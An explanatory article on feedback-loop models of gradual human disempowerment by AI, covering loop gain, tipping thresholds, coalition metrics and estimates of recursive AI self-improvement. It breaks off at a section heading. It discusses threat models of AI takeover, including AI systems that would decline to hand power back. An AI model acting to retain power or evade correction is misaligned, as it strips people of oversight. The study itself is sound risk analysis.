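# Loop gain and tipping thresholds in models of AI-driven human disempowerment

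## The claim that lost influence feeds on itself

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the work and judgement that these systems used to need from people. This could happen without any machine seizing power. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, developed the concept as a contrast to scenarios of abrupt takeover. By October 2026 it had reached general readers through articles such as CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. Part of the hypothesis is that a loss of influence in one part of society causes further losses elsewhere, which then worsen the original loss. Engineers and mathematicians have long had tools for analysing this kind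 of feedback, which can be used to work out when a small loss fades away and when it grows.

### Why institutions serve people, and how that could stop

People control institutions partly by explicit means such as votes and purchases. Kulveit and colleagues put at least as much weight on a less visible source of control, institutions' dependence on people. A firm needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a film studio needs writers and an audience. An institution that needs people has to keep them tolerably content, whatever its leaders would prefer, and nobody had to design this safeguard. If AI systems can do the same work better or more cheaply, institutions depend less on people and have less reason to heed them. The argument doesn't require an AI system that plans to take over, since each employer or ministry can make the switch for ordinary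 reasons.

Losses of influence can also spread between sectors. One version of the feedback loop starts in the economy. Suppose firms replace much of their staff with AI. Wages fall as a share of national income, and the government comes to rely on taxes from companies that employ few people. The mechanism is fiscal dependence. A government that no longer needs its citizens' earnings or labour has less reason to bargain with them, so people lose influence over the state.

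When people lose influence over the state, they also lose influence over culture, because the state regulates and funds the places where people form their opinions. Governments run schools, fund broadcasters, write press law and set the limits of surveillance. A government that can do without public support has less reason to keep these places independent, and it has AI tools for watching and persuading people.

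Culture then affects the economy by changing norms about what to delegate to AI. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and the material that spreads best makes relying on AI look normal, customers and staff will object less when a firm hands purchasing, hiring or management to AI. Firms will then replace more people, which completes the feedback loop.

A circle that runs in the other direction is just as easy to describe. In *Memetic Capture* (2026), a policy paper on AI and culture, misaligned culture leads to misaligned politics, politics to misaligned economic regulation, and regulation to faster AI adoption, which damages culture further. The paper calls culture the entry point of the spiral. The entry point may matter for where to intervene, but if the strength of each step is constant, it doesn't affect whether the circle amplifies a disturbance, because the disturbance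 passes through the same steps wherever it starts. As evidence, the paper cites the effects of social media recommendation algorithms on political discourse, elections and trust in institutions. At best, this evidence supports the step from culture to politics. It doesn't give the strength of that step or any other, and without those strengths there is no way to tell whether the circle amplifies a disturbance.

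### From a story to arrows and numbers

The variables E, S and C are the amounts of *influence lost* in the economy, the state and culture. These amounts only have meaning relative to a reference level, which the modeller has to state. If that level is the influence people had in 2020, then E = 0 means they have as much influence over the economy as they did then, E = 0.3 means they have lost three tenths of it, and a negative value means they have gained some. A reader who thinks most people had very little say over the economy in 2020 can choose another baseline, but this changes the zero point and every statement about how much people have lost. Influence also has no natural unit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could end or disempower humanity, puts human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 and ties even the top of the scale to a "chosen assessment".

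An arrow from E to S with a plus sign means that more influence lost in the economy leads to more influence lost in the state, and a minus sign means that it leads to less. All three arrows in the circle above have a plus sign. Each arrow also needs a *coupling strength*, the lasting change in one variable caused by a lasting unit change in another, with all else held fixed. The definition specifies lasting changes because a temporary change has a smaller effect than a permanent one. Coupling strengths are hard to estimate from historical data because nothing else stays fixed in a real society.

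Four ideas from the study of dynamic systems do most of the work from here on.

- An *equilibrium* is a state in which nothing changes. A bath with the tap running and the drain open reaches one when as much water leaves as comes in.
- An equilibrium has *stability* if small disturbances die out. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a nudge. A marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl is also at equilibrium, but any nudge sends it off.
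- A *reinforcing loop* returns a disturbance with the same sign. In a bank run, withdrawals frighten other customers, who withdraw their money too.
- A *balancing loop* returns a disturbance with the opposite sign. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room cools and off when it warms.

A loop is balancing if an odd number of its arrows have minus signs, and reinforcing otherwise. Whether a reinforcing loop amplifies a disturbance enough to overcome the system's tendency to settle depends on its *loop gain*, written g. The loop gain is the product of the coupling strengths around the loop, evaluated at a stated equilibrium.

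### Two small models

The *chain model* puts numbers on the circle from economy to state to culture and back:

$$\tau\frac{dE}{dt} = a - E + 0.9\,C, \qquad \tau\frac{dS}{dt} = -S + 0.8\,E, \qquad \tau\frac{dC}{dt} = -C + 0.7\,S$$

The left-hand sides are rates of change. On the right, a is an outside pressure on the economy, such as a fall in the price of AI labour. The terms −E, −S and −C pull each variable back towards the reference level and represent all the ordinary ways people regain lost influence. The *relaxation time* τ is the time a variable, left to itself, takes to close about 63% of its distance to equilibrium. The remaining terms represent the arrows. For example, if the loss in the economy rises by 0.10 and stays there, the loss in the state ends up 0.08 higher. The numbers 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 are invented and are not estimates for any actual society. Their product, the loop gain,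 is about 0.5.

The chain model is linear, meaning that double the cause always gives double the effect. That makes it easy to calculate with and limits what it can represent. Apart from one borderline case, a linear model has a single equilibrium for each level of pressure. Disturbances either die out around it or grow without end, so a society that slides from one resting state into another and stays there does not fit. For that one needs a curve, and the *saturating model* has about the simplest one that will do:

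$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a - x + k\,\frac{x^2}{1+x^2}$$

The single variable x stands for influence lost in society as a whole, a is again the outside pressure, and time is measured in units of the relaxation time. The last term represents the whole loop, with k as the reinforcement strength. For small losses the term is close to zero, because squaring a small number makes it much smaller. This reflects the assumption that a society barely notices a slight loss, so little follows from it. As x grows, the term rises steeply, reaches half its maximum at x = 1, and then flattens out towards k, because the damage the loop can do is limited. Since x = 1 marks the steep middle of the curve rather than total loss, x can exceed 1. The values of k and a in the examples are also invented.

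### Three claims that people run together

Discussions of disempowerment move easily from the claim that these losses reinforce each other to the claim that the process runs away, and then to the claim that it cannot be reversed. In the saturating model, with suitable numbers, each of these claims can be true while the next is false.

With k = 1 and a steady pressure of a = 0.2, x settles at about 0.27, compared with 0.2 if there were no reinforcement. The loop makes the outcome about a third worse, but x stops rising there and returns to zero when the pressure ends. Documenting every causal link in the loop therefore establishes only that reinforcement exists and makes the outcome worse, not that x would keep rising or stay high after the pressure ends.

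*Runaway* means that an arbitrarily small disturbance grows away from an equilibrium. With k = 1.8 and a = 0.12, the model has an unstable equilibrium near x = 0.62, and the slightest upward push from there carries x to about 1.13. If the outside pressure a is then removed, x falls back to zero, because at k = 1.8 the loop is too weak to sustain a loss on its own.

A loss is *self-sustaining* if it persists after the outside pressure that caused it is gone. With k = 2.5 and no pressure, x = 0 is a stable equilibrium. Small disturbances die out, so anyone who tested the system with small nudges would find it healthy. But a pressure of 0.2 lasting five relaxation times pushes x past 0.5, after which x rises to 2 without further pressure and stays there. A single push that is large enough and lasts long enough can therefore cause a self-sustaining loss even if society starts in a stable state.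 MIT summarises a model with a similar tipping point, in which very accurate AI discourages people from learning for themselves until shared knowledge falls below a critical level.

Even a self-sustaining loss need not be permanent. In the last example, a sustained counter-pressure of about 0.28 would bring x back down from 2, though people might no longer be able to exert it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses separate quantities for how much agency people have at a given time and for the estimated probability that they avoid losing it permanently. Low agency at a given time does not imply that this probability is low. The paper does not count dependence, temporary delegation or a finite interruption of control as permanent loss.

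### The missing brakes

Much of the published criticism of gradual disempowerment concerns which causal links the models should include. The fullest version so far is Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026. It examines two scenarios, the one by Kulveit and colleagues and a 2025 account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many lesser AI harms accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička argues that both contain only reinforcing feedback. People watch society slide towards catastrophe and do almost nothing about it, which he thinks fits poorly with the history of technology.

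He misses several different kinds of mechanism. People act on their interpretations of a new technology, much as customers can ruin a sound bank by believing that it is unsound. They also organise, as when English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, rural rioters broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 with demands for rules on AI. Early choices lock in later ones, as happened when one railway gauge won out over others. The European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions that AI may spread through them at different speeds and with different results. And people who feel they are losing a freedom tend to fight for it, which psychologists call reactance.

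Some of this is easy to model. Protest that leads to protective rules is an arrow with a minus sign, which creates a balancing loop. Differences between countries require a separate copy of the model for each country, with its own coupling strengths, so that one may tip while another does not. The saturating model already includes lock-in, since the loss stays at 2 after the pressure has ended. The chain model also includes negative feedback, in the terms that pull each variable back. Once these are in place, the complaint that the scenarios leave out negative feedback becomes a question of how strong the backlash would have to be to stop the growth. We can use a model to calculate that strength, but not to predict whether people will push back that hard.

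Some of the missing mechanisms would strengthen the feedback loop rather than weaken it. Jedlička expects some people to form attachments to AI companions, and he imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs and fortunes depend on further expansion. A model that included all his mechanisms could therefore be more or less stable than the original story.

The underlying disagreement seems to be about how resistance changes as people lose influence. Jedlička reads Kulveit and colleagues as assuming that a security apparatus equipped with AI would prevent a revolution. In model terms, the balancing arrow weakens as the loss grows. Jedlička instead expects grievance to build and the arrow to strengthen, perhaps abruptly. His historical cases show that resistance forms, but they are weaker evidence that it works. He grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Their employers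 also still needed workers, which would no longer be true if the disempowerment argument is right.

A model with fixed coefficients cannot capture one part of the critique. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a social discontinuity caused by the expectation of a technological breakthrough, possibly well before the breakthrough itself. When people change their behaviour in response to a forecast, the coupling strengths in the forecast no longer hold. A modeller can add an arrow for anticipation but would have to guess its form, and one-off events such as a war or a revolution have no arrow at all. Jedlička offers his mechanisms as a way to widen the range of scenarios, and acknowledges that he has no predictive model and no systematic procedure for building scenarios from them. He also allows that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest breaks out.

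### Measuring the loss: RAND's decisive coalitions

Both running models treat the amount of influence lost as a known quantity. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, addresses how to measure it. The report draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if the outcome follows whatever its members agree on, and a decisive coalition is *minimal* if it would lose that power by losing any one member. The report proposes three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them.

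A committee of five that decides by simple majority shows how this works (the example is an invention). Any three members can carry a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions. Now AI systems take over seats one at a time:

| Seats held by AI | Minimal coalitions without any AI | Minimal coalitions of AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

A minimal coalition still has three members, and only its composition changes. Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway AI enfranchisement. In human disenfranchisement, people drop out of the decision. If two of the five members leave and nobody replaces them, two votes are enough. In the third pathway, agenda control, the committee keeps its five human members, but an AI system picks which two of fifty proposals they see. Counting voters would not reveal it. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview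 with Boudreaux, describes agenda control as the most subtle of the three and "practically invisible".

In the table, when the first AI takes a seat on the committee, x rises from 0 to 0.2 if it measures the AI share of seats, but from 0 to 0.6 if it measures the share of minimal coalitions that include at least one AI. Moon and Boudreaux hope that their metrics will help to detect nonlinear acceleration, but some of the curvature in any series of these measurements will come from the choice of metric.

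Coalition metrics record how decision power is distributed at a given time, and repeated measurement shows a trend. The larger difference from a loop model is that a loop gain describes whether the system would counteract or amplify a further small loss of influence. In RAND's interview, Boudreaux does give reasons why a loss might last. AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back, people would have lost the skills to take it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly. These are arguments for a self-sustaining loss, but like the circle through economy, state and culture, they are qualitative and don't estimate how strong each effect is.

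Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state, a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice, and they suggest monitoring how far a society is from it. As worded, a small human junta would qualify too, so it matters a great deal who is in the coalition. The distance to the end state can also be a poor guide to the distance from the point of no return. In the saturating model with k = 2.5, the loss ends at x = 2, but once x passes 0.5 it continues to that level without outside pressure. An auditor who found x at 0.6 and measured only the gap to 2 would report plenty of room left, even though x had already passed the point of no return.

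## Calculating the gain around one loop

An auditor who knows how much influence people have lost still doesn't know whether the next small loss will fade or grow. In the chain model, multiplying the three coupling strengths settles it:

$$g = 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.504$$

A loss shrinks to about half its original size after one pass around the loop. Because the model is linear, this gain is the same at every equilibrium.

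### Adding up the rounds

Suppose AI labour gets cheaper and the outside pressure a rises by 0.10 for good. The economy loses 0.10 directly. The state then loses 0.8 of that, or 0.08, and culture loses 0.7 of 0.08, or 0.056. Culture passes 0.9 of its loss back to the economy, which loses a further 0.0504. The second trip round the loop adds 0.0254, the third 0.0128, and so on. The total is a geometric series:

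$$0.10\,(1 + g + g^2 + g^3 + \dots) = \frac{0.10}{1-g} = \frac{0.10}{0.496} \approx 0.202$$

The factor 1/(1 − g) is the *amplification*, here about 2.0, so about half of the economy's eventual loss comes from the pressure itself and half from feedback. The state ends up 0.161 lower and culture 0.113 lower. Setting all the rates of change to zero gives the same result, since the three equations then reduce to E = a + 0.504E. The rounds are only a way to calculate the total, since all three variables change at once in the model.

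The formula is misleading when g exceeds 1. At g = 1.2 it gives an amplification of −5, which would mean that a pressure that reduces people's influence leaves them with more of it. The model does have an equilibrium there, but it is unstable, and the series behind the formula has no finite sum. Anyone who uses the formula without first checking that g is below 1 can get a reassuring result for a runaway system.

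The chain model has a gain of 0.504, so if only one coupling changes, it has to rise by a factor of 1/0.504, or 1.98, to reach the threshold of 1, whichever of the three it is. If all three rise together, each needs to rise by only 26%, to about 1.01, 0.88 and 1.13, because the increases multiply. A study that examined each link separately and found a modest change in each could easily miss that the loop had reached the threshold. Losses also grow considerably well below the threshold. If each coupling rises by 10%, the gain rises to 0.67 and the amplification from 2.0 to 3.0, so the same outside pressure causes a 50% larger loss.

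### How long recovery takes

The amplification describes where the system settles but not how soon. To find the speed, let E, S and C stand for distances from equilibrium, and look for a pattern in which all three shrink or grow at one common rate λ. The equations of the model become

$$(1+\tau\lambda)E = 0.9\,C, \qquad (1+\tau\lambda)S = 0.8\,E, \qquad (1+\tau\lambda)C = 0.7\,S$$

Multiply the three together and E, S and C cancel, which leaves

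$$(1+\tau\lambda)^3 = g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = -\frac{1-g^{1/3}}{\tau}$$

The cube root of 0.504 is 0.796, so a disturbance shrinks at a rate of 0.204/τ. It takes about 4.9τ to lose 63% of its size, whereas an isolated variable would take τ, so a loop that doubles the loss also makes recovery take nearly five times as long. The cubic equation's other two solutions describe patterns that fade within about 0.7τ.

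The chain model gives all three sectors the same relaxation time, which simplifies the calculation but is probably wrong. The couplings determine whether a small loss fades, and the relaxation times affect only how long that takes. For example, if culture takes ten times as long to settle as the economy and the state, the threshold stays at g = 1, but the recovery time rises from 4.9τ to about 22τ.

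| Loop gain g | Lasting loss per unit of lasting pressure | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.504 | 2.0 | recovers in 4.9τ |
| 0.8 | 5 | recovers in 14τ |
| 0.95 | 20 | recovers in 59τ |
| 1.2 | no limit | doubles every 11τ |
| 3 | no limit | doubles every 1.6τ |

Above the threshold, the same formula gives a growth rate, which is low close to the threshold. At g = 1.2, a disturbance doubles about every 11τ. If τ were five years (another invented number), the doubling time would be 55 years at g = 1.2 and under eight years at g = 3. The definition of "runaway" requires only that a small disturbance grows, however slowly.

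Observers who judged by speed alone would make the reverse mistake and worry about the wrong society. In the chain model with its original gain of 0.504, a sudden lasting pressure of 0.4 removes more than 0.25 of people's economic influence within one relaxation time. With a gain of 1.2 and a disturbance of 0.01, the loss after one relaxation time is only about 0.011.

Growth in the chain model is never faster than exponential, because each trip round the loop takes a fixed time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of how fast self-improving AI could grow, calls this the generation time. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. It's hard to see how that could happen for laws, schools and habits of delegation.

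### Why the units cancel

Influence has no natural unit, but the loop gain is the same whichever units the modeller chooses. Suppose the modeller measures loss in the state in percentage points instead of as a fraction. A unit loss in the economy now lowers influence over the state by 80 points, so the first coupling rises from 0.8 to 80. Each point lost in the state lowers influence over culture by only 0.007, so the second coupling falls from 0.7 to 0.007. The two changes cancel, and the product is still 80 × 0.007 × 0.9 = 0.504.

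Changing the unit of any variable on the loop leaves the loop gain the same, because it multiplies the slope of the incoming arrow by some factor and divides the slope of the outgoing arrow by the same factor. The gain also stays the same if the modeller replaces a scale with a smoothly curved version of it, as long as all the slopes are taken at the same equilibrium. So the choice of metric can produce an apparent acceleration without changing the loop gain.

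A single coupling therefore can't be used to judge stability, because its value can be 0.8 or 80 depending on the scale. The incoming and outgoing arrows must also use the same measure of each variable. If one research team estimates how falling wages affect voter turnout, and another estimates how ministers' dependence on AI advice affects the press, both may describe their subject as influence over the state. But multiplying their results would give a meaningless number, because the units of turnout and dependence don't cancel.

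### When a product below one is enough

The rule that a gain below 1 means stability is much older than its use in models of society, and it applies beyond the chain model. George Zames, a control engineer, published what engineers now call the *small-gain theorem* in 1966. It concerns two systems that are each stable by themselves and are connected in a loop, so that each one's output is the other's input. The *gain* of each system is the largest factor by which it can magnify any incoming signal, with a signal's size measured by its strength over its whole duration. If the product of the two gains is below 1, the connected system is also stable, meaning that a bounded disturbance from outside produces only a bounded response. The theorem holds even if the systems are nonlinear or their behaviour changes over time.

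In the chain model, the gain in this sense equals the coupling strength. The state takes time to react, so it responds less to a rapidly fluctuating economy than to a lasting change, which is therefore the worst case. The same is true of culture and the economy, so the product of the gains is again 0.504.

The two numbers differ when part of the loop overshoots. For example, a legislature might answer every scandal with a burst of new laws and then repeal most of them. Its lasting response is small, but scandals that arrive at certain intervals could produce very large swings. A researcher who measured only the lasting effect would get a low coupling strength and wrongly conclude that the theorem applied.

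For a loop made only of reinforcing steps like those in the chain model, g < 1 is also *necessary* for stability. The left-hand side of (1 + τλ)³ = g equals 1 at λ = 0 and rises without limit as λ increases. So if g is above 1, the two sides are equal at some positive λ, which corresponds to a growing pattern. The same argument works when the three relaxation times differ.

For loops in general, a product below 1 is sufficient for stability but not necessary, because the theorem uses only the size of each response and ignores its sign and timing. For example, changing the sign of one arrow in the chain makes the loop balancing. If the product is then −2, the theorem doesn't guarantee stability, because the product's size is well above 1. The system is stable anyway, because each trip round the loop pushes against the original disturbance, though a much stronger balancing chain would oscillate.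 When only the maximum size of the responses is known, 1 is still the best limit available, because for any larger product there are systems with those gains that are unstable when connected.

A later extension replaces each fixed gain with a curve that gives the largest output for an input of each size. The test is then whether a disturbance that goes round the loop comes back smaller than it started, for every size of disturbance. In the saturating model with no outside pressure, a loss of x comes back as kx²/(1 + x²), so the test is

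$$\frac{k\,x^2}{1+x^2} < x \quad \text{for all } x > 0, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad k < x + \frac{1}{x}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at x = 1, where it equals 2, so if k is below 2, a loss of any size dies out once the pressure ends. With k = 2.5, the test fails for losses between 0.5 and 2, the same range in which a loss grows by itself. The gain at the equilibrium x = 0 can't be used to find this range. It is exactly zero because the curve is flat there, and a gain calculated at one equilibrium only describes small disturbances around that equilibrium.

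Even a model that passes the extended test can jump from a small loss to a large one. With k = 1.8 and a steady pressure of 0.12, the saturating model passes, which guarantees that the loss will not exceed 1.2. But the model has three equilibria under that pressure, at about 0.17, 0.62 and 1.13, with loop gains of 0.58, 1.16 and 0.79. A push past the middle equilibrium moves society from the lowest to the highest, where the loss is still below 1.2. Ruling out such jumps requires a stricter condition, one that limits the steepest slope of the curve.

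### What goes wrong when balancing loops are missing

If Jedlička is right that the disempowerment scenarios leave out balancing feedback, the size of the resulting error is easy to work out. Add one balancing loop to the chain model, in which economic losses provoke protests that lead to protective rules. Let b be the amount by which these rules eventually reduce the economic loss for each unit of loss that remains. Setting the rates of change to zero now gives

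$$E = a + gE - bE, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E = \frac{a}{1 - g + b}$$

With g = 0.504 and b = 0.5, the amplification falls from 2.0 to almost exactly 1, so the protests cancel the feedback and leave only the original pressure. With g = 1.2, a modeller who left out the protests would predict runaway. If the protests are included and rules respond about as quickly as everything else, the system is stable and amplifies the pressure by a factor of 3.3. That outcome is still bad, but it calls for different measures than runaway does.

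The omission can also hide a danger. If g stays at 1.2 while b declines as protest loses its effect, the loss runs away once b drops below 0.2, even though none of the three reinforcing couplings has changed. A monitoring programme that tracked only those couplings would not detect the change. Jedlička disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about resistance, and that disagreement would show up in the value of b.

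Adding the missing loops takes more than drawing another arrow, because historical data already include the effects of people's resistance. Suppose a lasting one-unit loss in the economy would reduce people's influence over the state by 0.8 units if nobody resisted, and that resistance recovers 0.5 units for every unit of loss that remains. The coupling estimated from historical data would then be 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53. A modeller who uses this estimate and adds a separate loop for resistance counts resistance twice. If AI surveillance has made resistance impossible, the correct coupling is 0.8, so a forecast that uses 0.53 would underestimate the loss of influence.

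Research on climate action also tends to focus on reinforcing loops. In *A dynamic systems approach to harness the potential of social tipping*, Eker, Wilson and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on how societies might shift rapidly towards low carbon emissions. They screened the results of a database search, plus five articles from an expert workshop, and categorised the 36 that remained. Most proposed interventions targeted reinforcing loops, and the literature tended to leave out balancing loops closely tied to them. For example, a campaign against fossil fuels can start a reinforcing loop in which people adopt a norm because others around them have done so. The campaign can also polarise opinion and provoke resistance from industry, both of which slow the norm's spread. The researchers whose work was reviewed were mostly looking for tipping that they wanted to happen, while writers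 on disempowerment fear it, but both groups may pay less attention to balancing loops because reinforcing loops are more interesting. Eker and colleagues also found that most of the evidence was narrative or came from selected literature, with little large-scale observation behind it.

### The nearest measured case: AI research

Nobody has measured the couplings between the economy, the state and culture. The closest loop with numerical estimates is the one in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. This loop is not one of the arrows in the chain model, but if it accelerated, it would affect society through the outside pressure a, by making AI labour cheaper and more capable.

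Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the same basic method of multiplying along the loop. Their couplings are *elasticities*, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Better AI models add to the effective research effort, research effort improves algorithms, and better algorithms produce more capable models from the same computing power. The condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

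$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effort gained from capability} \times \text{capability gained from algorithms} > 1$$

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. For the third number they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. Its historical relation to computing power implies a value of about 6.5. There is hardly any direct evidence for the second number, so they solve for the value at which the loop reaches the threshold, which is a rise in research effort of about 15% for each extra ECI point.

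To see whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues compare two models from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not yet shown a clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point, which implies a loop gain of roughly 0.56. They conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, and they think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

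The units cancel here as well. The value of 6.5 depends on how one converts the index into a quantity of capability, but the paper notes that the loop gain does not.

The thresholds for the two loops mean different things, so the similarity between 0.56 and the chain model's 0.504 doesn't show that the loops are about equally safe. In the chain model, a gain below 1 means that a disturbance dies out. Algorithmic knowledge doesn't return to a resting level in this way, since researchers don't forget last year's improvements. The threshold in the paper separates growth that speeds up from growth that slows down when human labour and computing power stay fixed, and AI keeps improving even below it. The paper's term "self-sustaining acceleration" therefore doesn't refer to a loss that persists after its cause has gone.

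The estimate is also fragile. Averaging over 16 points hides any change along the way. If the whole fourfold increase had come in the last eight points, each of those would have added 19%, which is above the threshold, and the paper says the effect is probably rising. The return to research is uncertain too. One estimate listed in the paper, which covers the whole training process rather than only its first stage, has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year. Using that figure and leaving the others unchanged would give a loop gain of about 1.2. By contrast, a survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would put the loop gain between about 0.14 and 0.28. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a substantial acceleration.

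The calibration also leaves out the loop in which better AI earns money that buys more computing power. This omission makes the estimate too low because the loop is reinforcing. The authors left it out partly because they expect it to be slower, and including it would require five more elasticities.

The technology writer Ramez Naam judges the loop to be much weaker in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He thinks it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures of Cunningham and colleagues imply that less than a doubling would be enough. In their formula, Naam's range would mean that AI had multiplied research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 points. Most of the gap therefore comes from disagreement about how much AI helps researchers, though they also disagree about diminishing returns to research.

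Naam relies partly on OpenAI's record of its own research work. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Their success rate fell to 80% at a task length of about 15 minutes, compared with three hours for a leading model on METR's coding benchmark. This is good evidence that AI could not yet do research alone, but weaker evidence about the coupling, because a tool that needs constant supervision can still make its user much faster.

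Newer evidence suggests a stronger coupling, at least at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of access to internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, a figure quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. Naam had argued in September that no acceleration was visible yet.

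Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the research but finds it hard to say by how much. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports sceptics' further objection that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

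That objection matters for the loop gain even if METR is right about training compute. The condition in Cunningham and colleagues' paper holds all outside inputs fixed, but Anthropic's were not. A company can also use computing power to run AI systems as research assistants. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used for internal coding assistance grew a hundredfold in six months. More assistants produce faster progress at any loop gain, just as a larger outside pressure produces a larger loss in the chain model. METR's finding is therefore evidence that capable AI adds a lot to research effort, but it does not show that the product has passed 1.

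*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a separate model. Progress can be rapid without self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. The paper adds that if organisations share their improvements, the industry can pass the threshold while every company remains below it, so an estimate for Anthropic alone would not rule out that the industry has passed it.

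A low estimate of the loop's present gain can be consistent with forecasts of acceleration at a later stage. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* concludes that the software loop is more likely than not to accelerate, but only after AI has fully automated the research. By then, the coupling from capability to research effort could be much higher than it was in 2026.

Even a confirmed acceleration would not show how much the research loop adds to the pressure on society. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy, and they think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, but much of the work that gives people influence over a firm or a ministry, such as deciding what to aim for and whom to trust, is hard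 to specify. Nobody has yet estimated how much faster AI is improving at that work.

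## Testing several loops with a reproduction number

Cunningham and colleagues left out a second loop, in which better AI earns money that buys more computing power. This omission can matter because two loops that would each die out alone can produce runaway growth when combined. Adding one arrow to the chain model is enough to show this.

Suppose that losses in the state also affect the economy directly. A government that depends less on its citizens has less reason to enforce labour law or to hire people where a machine would do, so a loss in the state causes a loss in the economy without passing through culture. If s is the strength of this arrow, the equation for the economy becomes

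$$\tau\frac{dE}{dt} = a - E + 0.9\,C + s\,S$$

and the other two equations stay the same. With s = 0.5, the new short loop from economy to state and back has a gain of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The long loop through culture still has a gain of 0.504.

### Why the gains add

When people lose one unit of influence in the economy, they also lose 0.8 units of influence over the state. That second loss reduces their influence in the economy by a further 0.904 units, 0.40 directly and 0.504 through culture. Together, the two loops amplify the initial loss by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.904), or 10.4, compared with 1.7 for the short, direct loop alone and 2.0 for the long loop through culture alone. Recovery is also slower, with a disturbance taking about 26τ to shrink by 63%, compared with 4.9τ for the long loop alone.

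If s rises to 0.65, the short loop has a gain of 0.52 and the sum is 1.024, so a small loss grows. The threshold for s is 0.62, where the two gains add up to exactly 1. Two research teams that each studied one loop would both correctly report that their loop, on its own, could almost double in strength before it ran away. Because the loss doubles only every 72τ, they could go a long time without noticing that the two loops together are past the threshold.

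Gains add in this simple way only when every loop shares a variable with every other. The general rule is a formula that the electrical engineer Samuel Mason published in 1956. It starts from the quantity

$$\Delta = 1 - \sum L_i + \sum L_iL_j - \sum L_iL_jL_k + \dots$$

where each L is the gain of one loop. The second sum includes only pairs of loops that have no variable in common, the third only triples of such loops, and so on. To find the lasting effect of a pressure on some variable, multiply the couplings along each path from the pressure to the variable. Then multiply each result by the Δ of the loops that the path does not touch, add everything up and divide by the Δ of the whole system.

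If the pressure falls on the economy and the loss is measured there too, the path between them contains no couplings, so its gain is 1, and it touches both loops. The formula gives 1/(1 − 0.40 − 0.504) ≈ 10.4, as before. If the pressure falls on culture instead, the short loop does not touch the path, and the loss in culture is (1 − 0.40)/0.096 = 6.25 times the pressure. The amplification depends on where the pressure falls, but the threshold doesn't, because Δ is 0.096 in both cases.

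The product terms matter once some loops are separate. Suppose that culture also feeds on itself, because people copy the habits of delegation they see around them, and let c be the strength of this effect. The copying loop shares culture with the long loop but has nothing in common with the short one. With s back at 0.5,

$$\Delta = 1 - 0.40 - 0.504 - c + 0.40\,c = 0.096 - 0.6\,c$$

which reaches zero at c = 0.16. A modeller who just added up the three gains would put the threshold at 0.096 and raise the alarm too early. For reinforcing loops, a sum below 1 is always safe, but a sum above 1 is not always dangerous.

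Δ alone can't show whether a system is stable either. If two unconnected loops each have a gain of 1.5, both run away, yet Δ = (1 − 1.5)² = 0.25, which is positive, as it is in a stable system. The reproduction number, which epidemiologists use, avoids this problem.

### Counting losses like infections

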